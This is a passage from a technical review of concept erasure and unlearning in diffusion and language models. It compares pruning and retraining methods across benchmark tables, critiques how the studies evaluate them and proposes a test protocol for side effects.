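| MACE | 58.5 | 78.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The largest correction is to SalUn's forgetting accuracy. The paper reports 22.3 percent, but SalUn's five per-class figures average 15.3 percent. Forget-It-All still ranks first, although the correction narrows its lead over SalUn.

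*ConceptPrune* and SPM have the same overall score, but *ConceptPrune* removed the targets and badly damaged the kept classes, while SPM left the targets in more than a third of the images. Given these results, an owner who has to remove explicit content would have little use for SPM, but one who sells a general image generator might prefer it.

Preserving accuracy also doesn't show how the damage is distributed across the kept classes. A model that draws each of five kept classes correctly 80 percent of the time gets the same score as one that always draws four correctly but can no longer draw the fifth.

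It is also unclear what counts as a good score. A method that removed the targets completely and left the other classes untouched would score 97.1 if the unedited model's preserving accuracy is 94.3 percent, but only 87.8 if it is 78.2 percent. Forget-It-All's 85.8 is well short of the best possible score in the first case and close to it in the second.

### Other painters and other cartoon characters

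All these kept classes are fairly unlike the targets. Chavhan and colleagues ran a harder test, checking four other painters' styles after removing Van Gogh's. The test also covers UCE and Concept Ablation, and higher CLIP scores are better in it.

| Painter | *ConceptPrune* | UCE | Concept Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 30.9 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| Dali | 31.2 | 30.3 | 28.9 |
| Picasso | 29.9 | 28.8 | 26.7 |
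| Da Vinci | 28.7 | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| Average | 30.2 | 30.3 | 28.9 |

On average, *ConceptPrune* does about as well as UCE and better than Concept Ablation. But it scores lowest of the three for Monet, whose style is the closest to Van Gogh's. UCE had an easier task because it removed less of Van Gogh's own style, which scored 34.3 after UCE's edit and 29.2 after *ConceptPrune*'s.

The test lacks scores for the unedited model, and it could also miss the loss of an artist's style. Each prompt consists of a painting's title and the artist's name, and many titles describe what is in the painting. A plain photograph of water lilies could therefore match a Monet prompt fairly well even if the model had lost Monet's style.

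Upman and colleagues use FID instead, and test concepts that vary in how closely they resemble the removed one. They remove Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and test three other cartoon characters, as well as dogs and legislators. FID appears to compare the edited model's images of each concept with the unedited model's, so zero would mean no measurable change.

| Method | Mickey | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
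|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 118.0 | 111.9 | 82.0 | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 38.4 | 41.6 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| SPM | 33.1 | 34.7 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 18.3 |
| AdaVD | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| CARE | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

For the first three methods, all the cartoon characters changed more than dogs and legislators did. The pattern is weaker for AdaVD and CARE, which changed legislators more than Mickey. Any change raises this kind of FID, even a harmless one such as Mickey facing the other way, so a second measure is needed to check whether the character is still recognizable.

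### Benchmarks of side effects

According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), evaluations of concept removal increasingly cover concepts similar to the target, prompts that combine several concepts, paraphrases, and unusual styles or settings.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduce EraseBench, a benchmark with more than 100 concepts. They group each target with related concepts that the model should keep. After removing "cat", they prompt for tigers and cheetahs, and after removing "goldfish", for guppies and koi. They also test pairs that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon. Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt.

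The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP recognized the removed concepts and the similar ones when used as a classifier. Results are averages over 10 target objects and 15 target artists. Receler trains small add-on modules, partly on adversarial prompts.

| Method | Removed objects | Similar objects | Removed artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
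| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

UCE preserved similar objects almost perfectly, but it also failed to remove many of the target objects. Incomplete removal doesn't fully explain its better preservation, because UCE and MACE removed artists about equally well, and UCE still preserved similar artists better by 12 points.

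AdvUnlearn and Receler, which both train against hostile prompts, did the most damage to the model's ability to reproduce the styles of similar artists. This fits the trade-off Lu and colleagues describe between limiting side effects and resisting such prompts. But for objects, the two methods preserved similar concepts about as well as MACE and ESD, so the trade-off isn't equally strong for every kind of concept.

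*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests models on 5,056 prompts, which pair each of 79 everyday objects with 64 combinations of size, color and material, such as "a small red wooden car". The benchmark uses four images per prompt, with the same random seeds before and after the edit.

A vision-language model recognized the kept concepts in 92.2 percent of the unedited model's images. After removal, it recognized them in 67.5 percent of images for UCE and between 55 and 60 percent for the other five methods. Removal did more damage to concepts closer to the target. In one example, after any of the methods removed "blue couch", the model could no longer draw a blue chair.

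The benchmark also tests for a side effect in which a removed object's attribute can appear on a kept object described in the same prompt. After the removal of "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird, which a classifier that checks only for a bird would count as a success. The kept object had the wrong attribute in 36 percent of the unedited model's images and in 54 to 62 percent after removal.

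Neither benchmark includes a pruning method. The attention maps in the second one suggest that the word "wooden" began to affect the bird instead of the bench. Pruning FFN-2 doesn't change the cross-attention weights, which might reduce this kind of error, but the image vectors entering later cross-attention layers still change. The best direct evidence that pruning harms closely related concepts is still that the model lost a few other dog breeds along with springers.

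### Ninety-four dog breeds

Other dog breeds would be a good test for that problem. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) use 94 of the 120 breeds in a standard collection of dog photographs, all of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 can draw consistently. They make 25 images per breed, from five prompts with five seeds each, and identify the breed in each image with a classifier trained for that purpose. Every breed they don't remove counts as a neighbor.

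Their own removal method, NLCE, also needs a list of neighbors to protect, and builds it in three steps:

1. It compares the target's text embedding with those of a large pool of terms, such as Wikipedia titles, and takes the most similar ones.
2. It drops abstract terms and those whose Wikipedia pages have few views.
3. It ranks the rest by visual similarity to the target, as measured by CLIP.

The first two result columns of this table show how often, in percent, the classifier recognized the kept breeds. GLoCE is an earlier method that edits only the part of the picture where the target appears.

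| Method | Bluetick removed | Ten breeds removed | CLIP score, ten breeds removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 100 | 34.99 |
| NLCE | 75.9 | 91.9 | 34.94 |
| GLoCE | 73.6 | 78.3 | 34.54 |
| SPM | 60.8 | 58.1 | 34.97 |
| AdaVD | 60.8 | 60.0 | 35.03 |
| UCE | 56.7 | 10.2 | 26.74 |
| MACE | 45.6 | 1.5 | 21.67 |

SPM's average CLIP score seems to hide a loss. With ten breeds removed, the score is practically unchanged, but the classifier recognizes only 58 percent of the dogs from the kept breeds. CLIP might well give a picture of the wrong breed nearly the same score as a picture of the right one.

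But SPM's edits may not have caused most of its loss in accuracy. If they had, removing ten breeds should lower accuracy more than removing one. SPM and AdaVD both score exactly 60.77 percent with the Bluetick removed, and their accuracy barely changes when ten breeds are removed. In a matching test on flowers, both methods stay between 67 and 71 percent whether one type or ten are removed.

A likelier cause is the way the 100 percent in the first row was obtained. No image model draws the right breed every time, so Shi and colleagues probably counted only prompts and seeds for which the unedited model had succeeded. Suppose a model gets the breed right in 80 percent of its pictures. If we keep only the prompts for those pictures and run them again from different noise, about 80 percent of the new pictures will be right, and accuracy will seem to have fallen 20 points without any edit. An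 edit that slightly changes every picture can have the same effect, even if it does the model no harm. Running the unedited model again from different noise would show how much of the loss comes from this selection.

This explanation can't account for the collapse of UCE and MACE, because their accuracy falls steeply when ten breeds are removed instead of one, and their CLIP scores fall too. NLCE preserved more of the other dogs after removing ten breeds (91.9 percent) than after removing one (75.9 percent), which makes little sense unless the two tests used different settings.

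### A test protocol

The following test would fill most of these gaps. It uses English springers as the target, but the same steps work for other concepts.

1. **Choose 30 concepts to keep.** Take ten close relatives, such as other spaniels and setters, ten more distant ones, such as cats and horses, and ten unrelated concepts, such as teapots. NLCE's three steps are a reasonable way to find the relatives. Don't use any concept that helped to choose the mask or its sparsity.
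2. **Check that the unedited model can draw them.** Generate a few images of each and replace the concepts that mostly fail. Then discard these images and use new seeds for the test, so that selection doesn't inflate the baseline.
3. **Generate 100 images per concept with each model.** Use ten prompts and ten seeds, and keep the sampler, the number of steps and all other settings identical for both models. Run the unedited model a second time with different seeds to see how much the scores vary without an edit.
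4. **Use a classifier that can tell the relatives apart.** For breeds, this means one trained on breeds. For styles, use prompts such as "a bicycle in the style of Monet", so that the subject doesn't give away the painter.
5. **Test for misplaced attributes.** Generate another 100 images from prompts such as "a brown English springer and a cup", and count how often the cup is brown in each model's images.
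6. **Compare the images in pairs.** For each concept, count the images that were right before the edit and wrong after it ($b$), and those that changed the other way ($c$). With $n$ pairs, the loss and its approximate standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

7. **Report every concept.** Give the loss for each of the 30, the average for each group of ten, and the forgetting accuracy of the same edited model. A loss among the unrelated concepts indicates general damage, and any additional loss among the relatives comes from their similarity to the target.

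With 100 pairs, 12 images lost and 4 gained are a net loss of 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. With 25 pairs, the number Shi and colleagues' design would provide, 3 lost and 1 gained would give the same net loss, but the standard error would be 8, too large to distinguish the loss from chance. Even with 100 pairs, one of 30 concepts could easily show a loss of two standard errors by chance, so the worst results are worth repeating with new seeds.

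The main comparison uses 3,000 images per model, a tenth as many as the usual COCO test. COCO scores are still useful for detecting broad damage to the model.

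## Selective pruning in language models

Language models contain the same kind of feed-forward block as a U-Net, and researchers prune them in a similar way to remove knowledge or skills. A language model predicts the next token in a single pass, so there are no denoising steps to choose among. Researchers also usually lack matched prompts, because it is hard to write the same page with and without programming ability. They instead compare a forget set, such as computer code, with a retain set of text the model should still handle well.

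### The forget-to-keep ratio

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, prune whole neurons instead of single weights. Their method, selective pruning, has five steps:

1. Run the model on both sets and record the activity $z$ of every hidden neuron in the feed-forward blocks.
2. Compute each neuron's importance on each set, by default its average absolute activity, $I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}|z(d)|$.
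3. Divide one by the other:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}.$$

4. Zero all the incoming and outgoing weights of the top-scoring 2 percent of neurons.
5. Score the remaining neurons again on the pruned model and repeat.

They rescore the neurons between rounds because the remaining ones can take over the function of those removed, and rescoring worked slightly better than pruning everything at once. They ran 50 rounds, until no neurons were left, and measured the model after each one. The measurements form a curve that shows how much general ability the model loses with each further loss of the skill.

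The denominator directly measures how active a neuron is on the retained text, which Forget-It-All only infers from the other concepts on its removal list. But the ratio doesn't reflect how active the neuron is overall. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, a neuron that averages 0.01 on code and 0.001 on other text scores about 10, while one that averages 6 and 2 scores 3. The first ranks higher although removing it probably changes very little. Forget-It-All ranks by the difference and would put the second first.

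### Removing code, toxicity and image classes

In the main test, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove programming ability while preserving performance on general text from the Pile, a large text collection, excluding its GitHub pages. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 35 percent also reduced accuracy on general text by 5 percent, and reducing it by 80 percent on code reduced it by 20 percent on general text. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, much as English springers are hard to separate from other dogs.

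They also pruned attention neurons, the units that carry information between tokens. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on general text.

| Pruned neurons | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons are clearly more selective than attention neurons in three of the four models. The paper describes them as marginally more selective in Pythia too, but the table shows attention slightly ahead. Pythia is the only model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the paper suggests that dropout makes neurons more specialized. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data and other details. Training the same model with and without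 dropout would be a better test.

Narrower targets cost much less. The next table includes two classes removed from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

| Removed | Forget score, before → after (%) | Retain score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, GPT-2 Large | 3.5 → 0.3 | Perplexity 18.0 → 18.5 |
| Toxic comments, Llama 2 7B | 1.5 → 0.0 | MMLU 33.6% → 33.0% |
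| Rockets, image classifier | 93.9 → 0.0 | Other classes 89.8% → 89.4% |
| Mushrooms, image classifier | 94.7 → 3.0 | Other classes 89.8% → 89.5% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For GPT-2, the method pruned 6.5 percent of the attention neurons, so the kind of neuron that is better to prune for the code task isn't necessarily the better kind for every task.

Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to be more likely than other methods to eradicate a behavior rather than hide it. Because of the cost, they didn't retrain the pruned models to test this.

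### Expert units and language neurons

Earlier work measured selectivity in other ways. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), Suau and colleagues treated every unit as a classifier for a concept. For each unit, they ranked sentences by how strongly the unit responded and computed the average precision, which is 1 if every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it. For example, if two of four sentences contain the concept and rank first and third, the average precision is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. They called a unit with high average precision an "expert" on the concept.

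With an average precision cut-off of 0.95, layers that expand the signal had experts for many more concepts than layers that project it back to its original size. This is consistent with the later pruning results, because the hidden neurons that feed FFN-2 are the output of an expanding layer. But average precision depends only on how a unit's activity ranks the sentences, so a unit can be a perfect expert even if its activity barely changes and removing it has no effect.

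Tang and colleagues looked for neurons that serve particular languages. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) defines $p_k$ as the probability that a neuron's activity is above zero on text in language $k$. Scaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives $q_k$, and the measure is their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

With three languages, a neuron active for only one has an entropy of 0, and one equally active for all three has an entropy of 1.10. The method selects neurons with low entropy, which according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) means the lowest 1 percent, after a threshold that excludes negligible activity. A neuron shared by several languages can still qualify. One equally active for two languages and silent for the third has an entropy of 0.69, and pruning it to remove one language would probably damage the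 other.

Counting only whether activity is above zero also loses information. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a neuron can be positive equally often in two languages while its values lie in clearly separate ranges. It compares the full distributions instead, using the area they share:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_a(v),\,p_b(v)\big)\,dv.$$

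An overlap of 1 means that the neuron behaves identically in both languages, and 0 means that its values never coincide.

Wanda's score has a related limitation, which is that it ignores the sign of a neuron's values. If a hidden neuron is always at +2 for golf balls and −2 for churches, the length of its vector of values is the same for both, so *ConceptPrune* would not distinguish between them. Hidden values in Stable Diffusion can be negative, but nobody seems to have counted how many neurons behave like this.

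### WAGLE

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, return to single weights and use the mask to choose which ones to retrain. Their score combines the gradients of the loss on the forget set, $\ell_f$, and on the retain set, $\ell_r$:

$$S_i = w_i\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial w_i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{\partial \ell_r}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial w_i}.$$

The first term is SNIP's product with its sign kept. The second term accounts for the retained data and is derived from how the other weights would readjust to keep $\ell_r$ low after a small change to $w_i$. Here $\gamma$ is a rough estimate of the curvature of $\ell_r$.

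Depending on $\gamma$, this is almost two different scores. Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^4$ when removing the Harry Potter books, which nearly eliminates the second term and leaves roughly the SNIP score. For most of their other tests they set it to $10^{-6}$, which multiplies the second term by a million, so the score depends mainly on the product of the two gradients. Because the method selects the weights whose scores have the greatest magnitude, it should then favor weights that strongly affect both sets instead of sparing them. That may be reasonable for choosing weights to retrain, but it would be a poor way to choose weights to zero.

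The TOFU benchmark consists of questions about invented authors, some of whom the model has to forget. The table shows average forgetting and average utility as percentages, and higher is better for both. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set, NPO treats the original answers as bad examples, and PO trains the model to decline to answer.

| Weights retrained | GradDiff | NPO | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
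| None | 24.5 / 90.4 | 24.5 / 90.4 | 24.5 / 90.4 |
| All | 51.6 / 81.2 | 95.8 / 56.2 | 72.3 / 88.9 |
| Random mask | 49.5 / 80.9 | 95.5 / 42.3 | 71.9 / 87.7 |
| Wanda mask | 27.5 / 88.2 | 32.9 / 86.3 | 66.3 / 70.6 |
| WAGLE mask | 53.5 / 81.3 | 96.0 / 61.9 | 74.2 / 89.4 |

WAGLE has the best forgetting score with all three objectives, but a random mask is never more than four points behind. WAGLE's clearest benefit is higher utility with NPO. Wanda does badly here because it selects weights by general importance, without any comparison to the forget set.

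WAGLE did better in a test on hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. With GradDiff, it lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 54.0 to 31.3 percent, and accuracy on MMLU only from 58.2 to 55.3 percent. Retraining all the weights lowered accuracy to 34.4 percent on the hazardous questions and 44.6 percent on MMLU. The results table has no random mask for comparison, so the benefit may come from retraining fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones.

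### Models that read text and pictures

A model that takes both pictures and text can forget a person when shown a photograph but still answer questions about them in plain text. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, try to prevent this with a method called MANU. It also zeroes whole neurons with the highest forget-to-keep ratio, but measures importance by comparing the two kinds of input. One of its four measures is

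$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|\bar Z_{\text{multi}} - \bar Z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar Z_{\text{multi}} + \bar Z_{\text{text}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar Z_{\text{multi}}$ is the neuron's average absolute activity on pictures with text and $\bar Z_{\text{text}}$ on text alone. Two others compare how often and how strongly the neuron is active, and the fourth measures how much its activity varies.

The formula fits the aim poorly. A neuron that responds equally strongly to a person's photograph and name has $I_{\text{abs}} = 0$, although pruning it is a natural way to try to remove the person from both images and text. Only the variance measure can give such a neuron a high score. Variance has no upper limit, while the other three measures can't exceed 1, so variance may dominate the sum in layers with large activations.

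Liu and colleagues tested MANU by removing 5, 10 or 15 percent of a set of invented personal profiles from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B. They report that it ranked first or second throughout and removed the profiles about equally well for both kinds of input. Methods based on gradient ascent sometimes removed more of the targeted information, for example with 15 percent of the profiles in LLaVA, but did the most damage to the knowledge the models were meant to keep.

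### Does locating knowledge help to remove it?

All these methods assume that finding where a model stores something helps in changing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption for causal tracing, a popular way of locating facts. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activity in a few layers at a time and infer that the layers that bring the answer back store the fact.

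Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. Editing worked more than 96 percent of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But when they repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five editing goals, including erasing a fact, tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percent of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others.

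This experiment controls for the layer, which matters because some layers are easier to edit no matter which fact is being edited. But it compares whole layers, so it doesn't show whether choosing particular neurons within a layer helps.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) retrained only 10 percent of a model's "value vectors", each of which contains one hidden neuron's outgoing weights, to make the model forget TOFU authors. They compared three ways of selecting the vectors with selecting the same number at random. To avoid favoring a method that forgets less, they measured the area under the curve of forgetting against retention, and how much the model had forgotten when its utility had fallen to 95 percent of its original value. Higher scores are better on both measures, so −14 is better than −16.

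| Selection | Area, Llama 3.1 8B | Forgetting at 95% utility | Area, OLMo 2 7B | Forgetting at 95% utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection scores best in every column. The Activations method multiplies a neuron's average activity by the length of its outgoing weights, which is close to Wanda's score for a whole neuron. It doesn't compare activity with a base prompt, so the result isn't a direct test of *ConceptPrune*. WAGLE normally scores single weights, and Lee and colleagues also tested it that way, retraining the top 80 percent. It again did slightly worse than random selection. But a random mask that large contains about 80 percent of the weights WAGLE selects, so this test provides little evidence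 about location.

To rule out the possibility that these selection methods had simply found the wrong neurons, Lee and colleagues controlled where the knowledge was stored. They trained a model on the authors it should remember, then taught it the authors it would later forget while allowing only a random 10 percent of the value vectors to change. Finally, they made it forget the second group by retraining either the same vectors or a different 10 percent. Across four training objectives, two models and five random seeds, the balance between forgetting and retention didn't differ significantly between the two choices (every p-value was above 0.3), so knowing the right location in advance didn't improve it.

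The experiment tests retraining, which can succeed on weights where zeroing fails, such as those in cross-attention. So the result doesn't imply that zeroing random weights would remove the concept of a golf ball as well as zeroing selected ones.

### Locating the mechanism

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the way a fact is localized affects whether editing the model removes it. In their account, early feed-forward layers look up facts about a subject, and later parts of the model extract the one needed to answer the question. Causal tracing and similar methods measure effects on the final answer, so they tend to find the extraction stage. Pruning or retraining that stage can leave the fact available by another route.

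They found where the model looks up an athlete's sport by training small classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations. In Gemma-7B, the classifiers' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7, so they retrained the feed-forward blocks in those layers. The table gives accuracy in percent after they made the model forget which athletes play basketball.

| Retrained part | Forget, usual prompt | Retain | Forget, multiple choice | MMLU |
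|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Retraining the locations chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing, removed the fact completely under the usual prompt, but the model still chose the right sport from four options in 76.7 percent of cases. Retraining the lookup layers also worked for multiple choice. Its advantage over retraining the whole model is much smaller than its advantage over tracing, so the results are stronger evidence that tracing picks bad locations than that the lookup layers are a uniquely good one.

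The random components did far worse here than in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may be one reason. Guo and colleagues reused the rate they had tuned for causal tracing. Lee and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each selection, and used six times the rate for the random selection as for Activations and WAGLE. A random set may need larger changes to have the same effect.

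Guo and colleagues also tested whether retraining brings the facts back. They edited a model's answers about which sports a group of athletes play, retrained it on the true answers for half of the athletes, and tested it on the other half. As much as 63 percent of the old answers returned after editing guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after editing the lookup layers. But editing the whole model or random components was competitive with editing the lookup layers on this test.

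Their experiment closest to pruning in image models trains a mask that sets individual weights to zero, as Yang and colleagues do in Stable Diffusion. This allows a comparison of locations with the same number of weights zeroed. Masks in every location removed the basketball facts when tested with the usual prompt, but only masks in the lookup layers also removed them when tested with multiple-choice questions. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter more than the retraining results suggest.

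In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods hardly change them. Directly ablating these vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment, tested whether unlearning methods change the weights where knowledge was planted. It trained language models with one and seven billion parameters on invented personal details, and training on each group of people could change only that group's own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. It then measured how well an unlearning method's changes picked out the right weights, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO made the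 model forget almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights, but it scored only 0.515 at locating them. The method given the weights scored 0.915, as expected, since it could change no others.

After further training on other people's details, models treated with the informed method leaked the fewest removed addresses. SimNPO was equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licenses. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that locating information precisely makes its removal more robust. This doesn't necessarily contradict the planted-knowledge result from Lee and colleagues, who didn't test recovery. But the informed method also used a different training objective from SimNPO, and the main comparison doesn't include the informed method's objective with a random mask, so it is unclear how much of the robustness comes from the location.

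### Controls missing from the image studies

The image-pruning experiments in the earlier sections lack most of these controls. Fan and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with a random one, but SalUn retrains the weights instead of pruning them. The main results for *ConceptPrune* and Forget-It-All compare complete methods, each with its own score, selection rule and number of pruned weights. Neither has a control that zeroes the same number of weights chosen at random from the high-scoring ones, which would distinguish damage to important weights from removal of the concept.

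Neither method has been tested on a planted concept. Researchers could train Stable Diffusion to generate an invented animal while updating only a random 2 percent of the FFN-2 weights, then check how many of those weights each method selects. A mask covering 2 percent of the layer would include about 2 percent of them by chance. As with the language models, a planted concept may be stored differently from one learned in ordinary training.

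The image studies also usually report one setting per method. Researchers could run ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All at several sparsities and compare forgetting at the settings where each loses 5 percent of accuracy on kept classes. To test for recovery, they could remove ten unrelated objects, retrain the pruned model on pictures of five, and see whether it can generate the other five again.
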